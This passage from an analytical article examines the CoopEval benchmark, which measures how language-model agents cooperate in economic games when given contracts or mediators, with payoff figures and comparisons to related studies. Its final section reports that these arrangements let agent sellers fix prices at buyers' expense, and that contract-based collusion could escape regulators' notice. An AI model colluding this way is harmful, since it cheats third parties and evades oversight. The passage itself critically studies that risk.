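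*new share = old share × e^(0.1 × average payoff)*, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1.

When one model earns half a point more than another, its share relative to the other's grows by about 5% per step. If that advantage lasted for 100 steps, the ratio would grow about 150-fold. The researchers ran 1,000 steps, so even small differences in payoff had large effects.

The average payoff rose to 0.999 with contracts and 1.000 with mediators, but fell without either. It also reached 0.992 with repeated play, which involved no binding agreement.

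The models did not learn during this simulation. GPT-4o played as badly at the end as at the beginning, but hardly anyone was still using it. The models that handled contracts and mediators well also earned the most, so users who care only about their own payoff would choose them. The simulation assumes that users can see which agents earn more and can switch freely.

The simulation doesn't show whether mediators started out behind because weaker models failed to delegate or because they made faulty proposals. Both problems disappear along with the weaker models, so the population would reach full cooperation under either explanation.

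### Who gained from the contracts

With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.138 without reasoning and 1.055 with it, both above the score of 1 that a player gets if everyone cooperates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557 with contracts but scored 0.863 with mediators.

A player can score above 1 only by taking points from another player. In the model of Christoffersen and colleagues, a proposer could collect the surplus by charging a fee for signing. CoopEval's contracts couldn't do this because they set payments by action and treated all players alike, so the payments cancelled when everyone chose the same action. Gemini therefore collected points only when another player acted differently, usually by breaking the terms and incurring a penalty.

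Claude's low average comes entirely from the public goods game. It averaged 0.85 in the other three games. In the public goods game, it earned 0.846 points, with a standard error of 0.624, which is less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Those figures are consistent with Claude earning about 1.47 points in two of the three repeats and about −0.4 in the third. The averages of Qwen3-30B and both versions of Gemini are consistent with an unusually high payoff in a single repeat.

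A few heavily penalized mistakes could have caused this drop. Claude could meet 36 combinations of partners in each repeat, so a fall from 1.47 to −0.4 amounts to roughly 67 points. Under a contract with a 21-point gap, three or four wrong moves would lose that many points. Without that repeat, Claude's overall average would have been about 0.87, close to its score with mediators. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that Claude is bad at contracts, but it does show how much an oversized penalty can lower the score of a model that nearly always cooperates.

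A payment only slightly above the minimum would still make cooperation the best choice, with much less risk. A cap on payments would protect the players further.

Mediators carry no such risk, because they can't move points between players. The worst possible result is the worst outcome of the original game. Results with mediators were still unequal, though. GPT-4o averaged 0.243, while its partners averaged between 0.583 and 0.868. GPT-4o did better with contracts, averaging 0.450.

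Gemini's surplus also depended on partners who made mistakes. After replicator dynamics removed most of these partners, the score of Gemini without reasoning fell from 1.138 to 0.999.

### When cooperation only needs confidence

CoopEval also included the stag hunt, which isn't a social dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, and either can catch a less valuable hare alone. Hunting the stag is the best choice if the other hunter does the same, so mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, but a hunter who tries for the stag alone catches nothing.

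Contracts helped the least of the four arrangements here. The models averaged 3.67 points without any arrangement, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 in repeated play, and at least 4.89 when they could see their partners' history. The most they could both earn was 5.

The result was largely due to GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Both averaged 3.53 with contracts, which for Qwen3-30B was no better than having no contract. With mediators, they averaged 4.61 and 4.81, slightly more than GPT-5.2 and one version of Gemini. These scores count against the idea that weaker models generally handle mediators badly, though the two models could also have earned them by hunting the stag themselves instead of through the mediator.

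A mediator suits the stag hunt because it can hunt the stag when both players delegate and the hare when only one does, so a player who delegates never hunts the stag alone. A contract adds payments to a game in which neither player was tempted to cheat, and the wrong payments can create that temptation.

*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes another result by Monderer and Tennenholtz, about a third party that can promise players money but can't act for them. If an outcome is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, the third party can make each player's part in it a dominant action by promising payments only for other outcomes. It then pays nothing if the players choose the equilibrium. In the stag hunt, for example, the third party could offer to compensate anyone who hunts the stag alone. This doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium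 there and the third party would have to pay for it every time.

### What each arrangement needs

Unlike a contract with side payments, a mediator can help agents whose users value different things or have no shared currency. But a mediator can choose only among the outcomes the game already offers.

Tewolde and colleagues give a small example of an outcome that a contract can achieve and a mediator cannot. One player can take a safe action that earns it 1 point and the other player nothing. The alternative earns it nothing and the other player 10. If the other player promises to pay it 5 points for choosing the alternative, both end up with 5. No mediator could arrange this, because no outcome of the original game gives the first player more than 1 point, and it would never delegate to a mediator that gave it less. The ambulance stuck behind slower cars has the same problem, because the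 drivers need something in return for making way.

Contracts also require more monitoring than mediators do. Whoever enforces a contract must know what each player did, which can be difficult for actions such as "translate this carefully". A mediator needs to know only who has delegated to it, because it carries out the cooperative action itself.

Agents give up control to get that advantage. A mediator for trading agents would need access to their accounts, and each user would have to trust it to follow its published rule. An agent under a contract still chooses its own actions. If cooperating turns out to be disastrous for a reason the terms didn't anticipate, it can defect and pay the penalty, whereas an agent that has delegated depends on the mediator's rule to cover the case.

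In games with many steps, agents also have to decide how long to give the mediator control. Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator alongside agents that were not language models, in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. The agents could delegate to it for a fixed number of steps at a time. Longer periods gave the mediator more power to raise the total payoff, but an agent couldn't withdraw before the period ended.

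When the researchers trained the mediator only to maximise the total, agents sometimes refused to delegate, either because the mediator's plan didn't suit them or because they could do better by exploiting those who had delegated. The researchers had to add constraints to the training so that each agent had a reason to join. Like a contract, a mediator designed for the good of the group must therefore be something each party prefers to staying out.

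Some mediators, such as *Pareto mediators*, also need to know a good deal about the players. In a restaurant game from *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), agents reserve tables at the same time and can choose to delegate. The mediator moves a delegating agent to a restaurant with spare capacity if this makes no other delegating agent worse off, so it has to know what would make each of them worse off. CoopEval's mediators don't need this knowledge because they follow a fixed list, and the players work out what the mediator should do when they write it.

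With more players, both contracts and mediators are harder to sustain, since one refusal can make either fail. An ordinary equilibrium also doesn't rule out several players leaving together. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in mediators that also withstand deviations by groups. Ivanov and colleagues left this problem to future work because the number of possible groups grows so quickly. Three players can form seven groups, counting single players, and ten can form 1,023. CoopEval didn't test group deviations either, since its players had no chance to agree on one.

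### How far the comparison reaches

The ranking applies to these particular versions of contracts and mediators. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, warns that the success of both may depend on the proposal and the vote, and that other designs could produce a different order. He suggests that contracts did well because they state plainly how the incentives have changed, while agents have to interpret a history of past behaviour themselves. This explanation is plausible, and the reputation result supports it, since the models did worse when they saw more of the history. But it wouldn't explain the stag hunt, where the same histories worked better than contracts.

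CoopEval also doesn't show whether a moderator would help, because no one chaired the talks or suggested terms in either condition. In the Minecraft experiments of Yocum and colleagues, the third party was a judge, and every version included it. No known study has had the same agents negotiate the same deal with and without a moderator while keeping enforcement fixed. Such a study would be fairly simple to run. The catering negotiations, in which models missed deals that would have benefited both sides, would suit it better than the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents hardly need help to find the terms.

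### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Contracts and mediators help any group cooperate, including one that wants to cheat outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support collusion. In the traveler's dilemma, one of their games, for example, cooperating sellers keep the price at 5, while competition would drive it down to 2.

Contracts raised the sellers' average earnings from 2.19 points to 4.13, and mediators raised them to 4.00. The benchmark scores this as a success because the buyers aren't players and their losses aren't scored, but in a real market, raising earnings this way would be price-fixing. The coconut sellers in Yan and colleagues' experiment used a very similar contract to keep prices low, so one can't tell from the form of an agreement whether it is harmful.

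Tewolde says work is under way to test whether these arrangements make harmful collusion easier, but there are no results yet. A regulator might find some forms of collusion easier to detect than others. If two sellers sign a contract that penalises low prices and both comply, no money changes hands, so their payment records would look normal and only the contract's text would reveal the collusion. If a mediator sets prices for both sellers, an inspector could examine that single system, although it could look like an ordinary pricing service.

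Giving buyers a vote on the sellers' contract would solve the problem in principle, since buyers would reject the contract or demand compensation. But a market can have thousands of buyers, and requiring everyone's consent would let any one of them block agreements that harm nobody.
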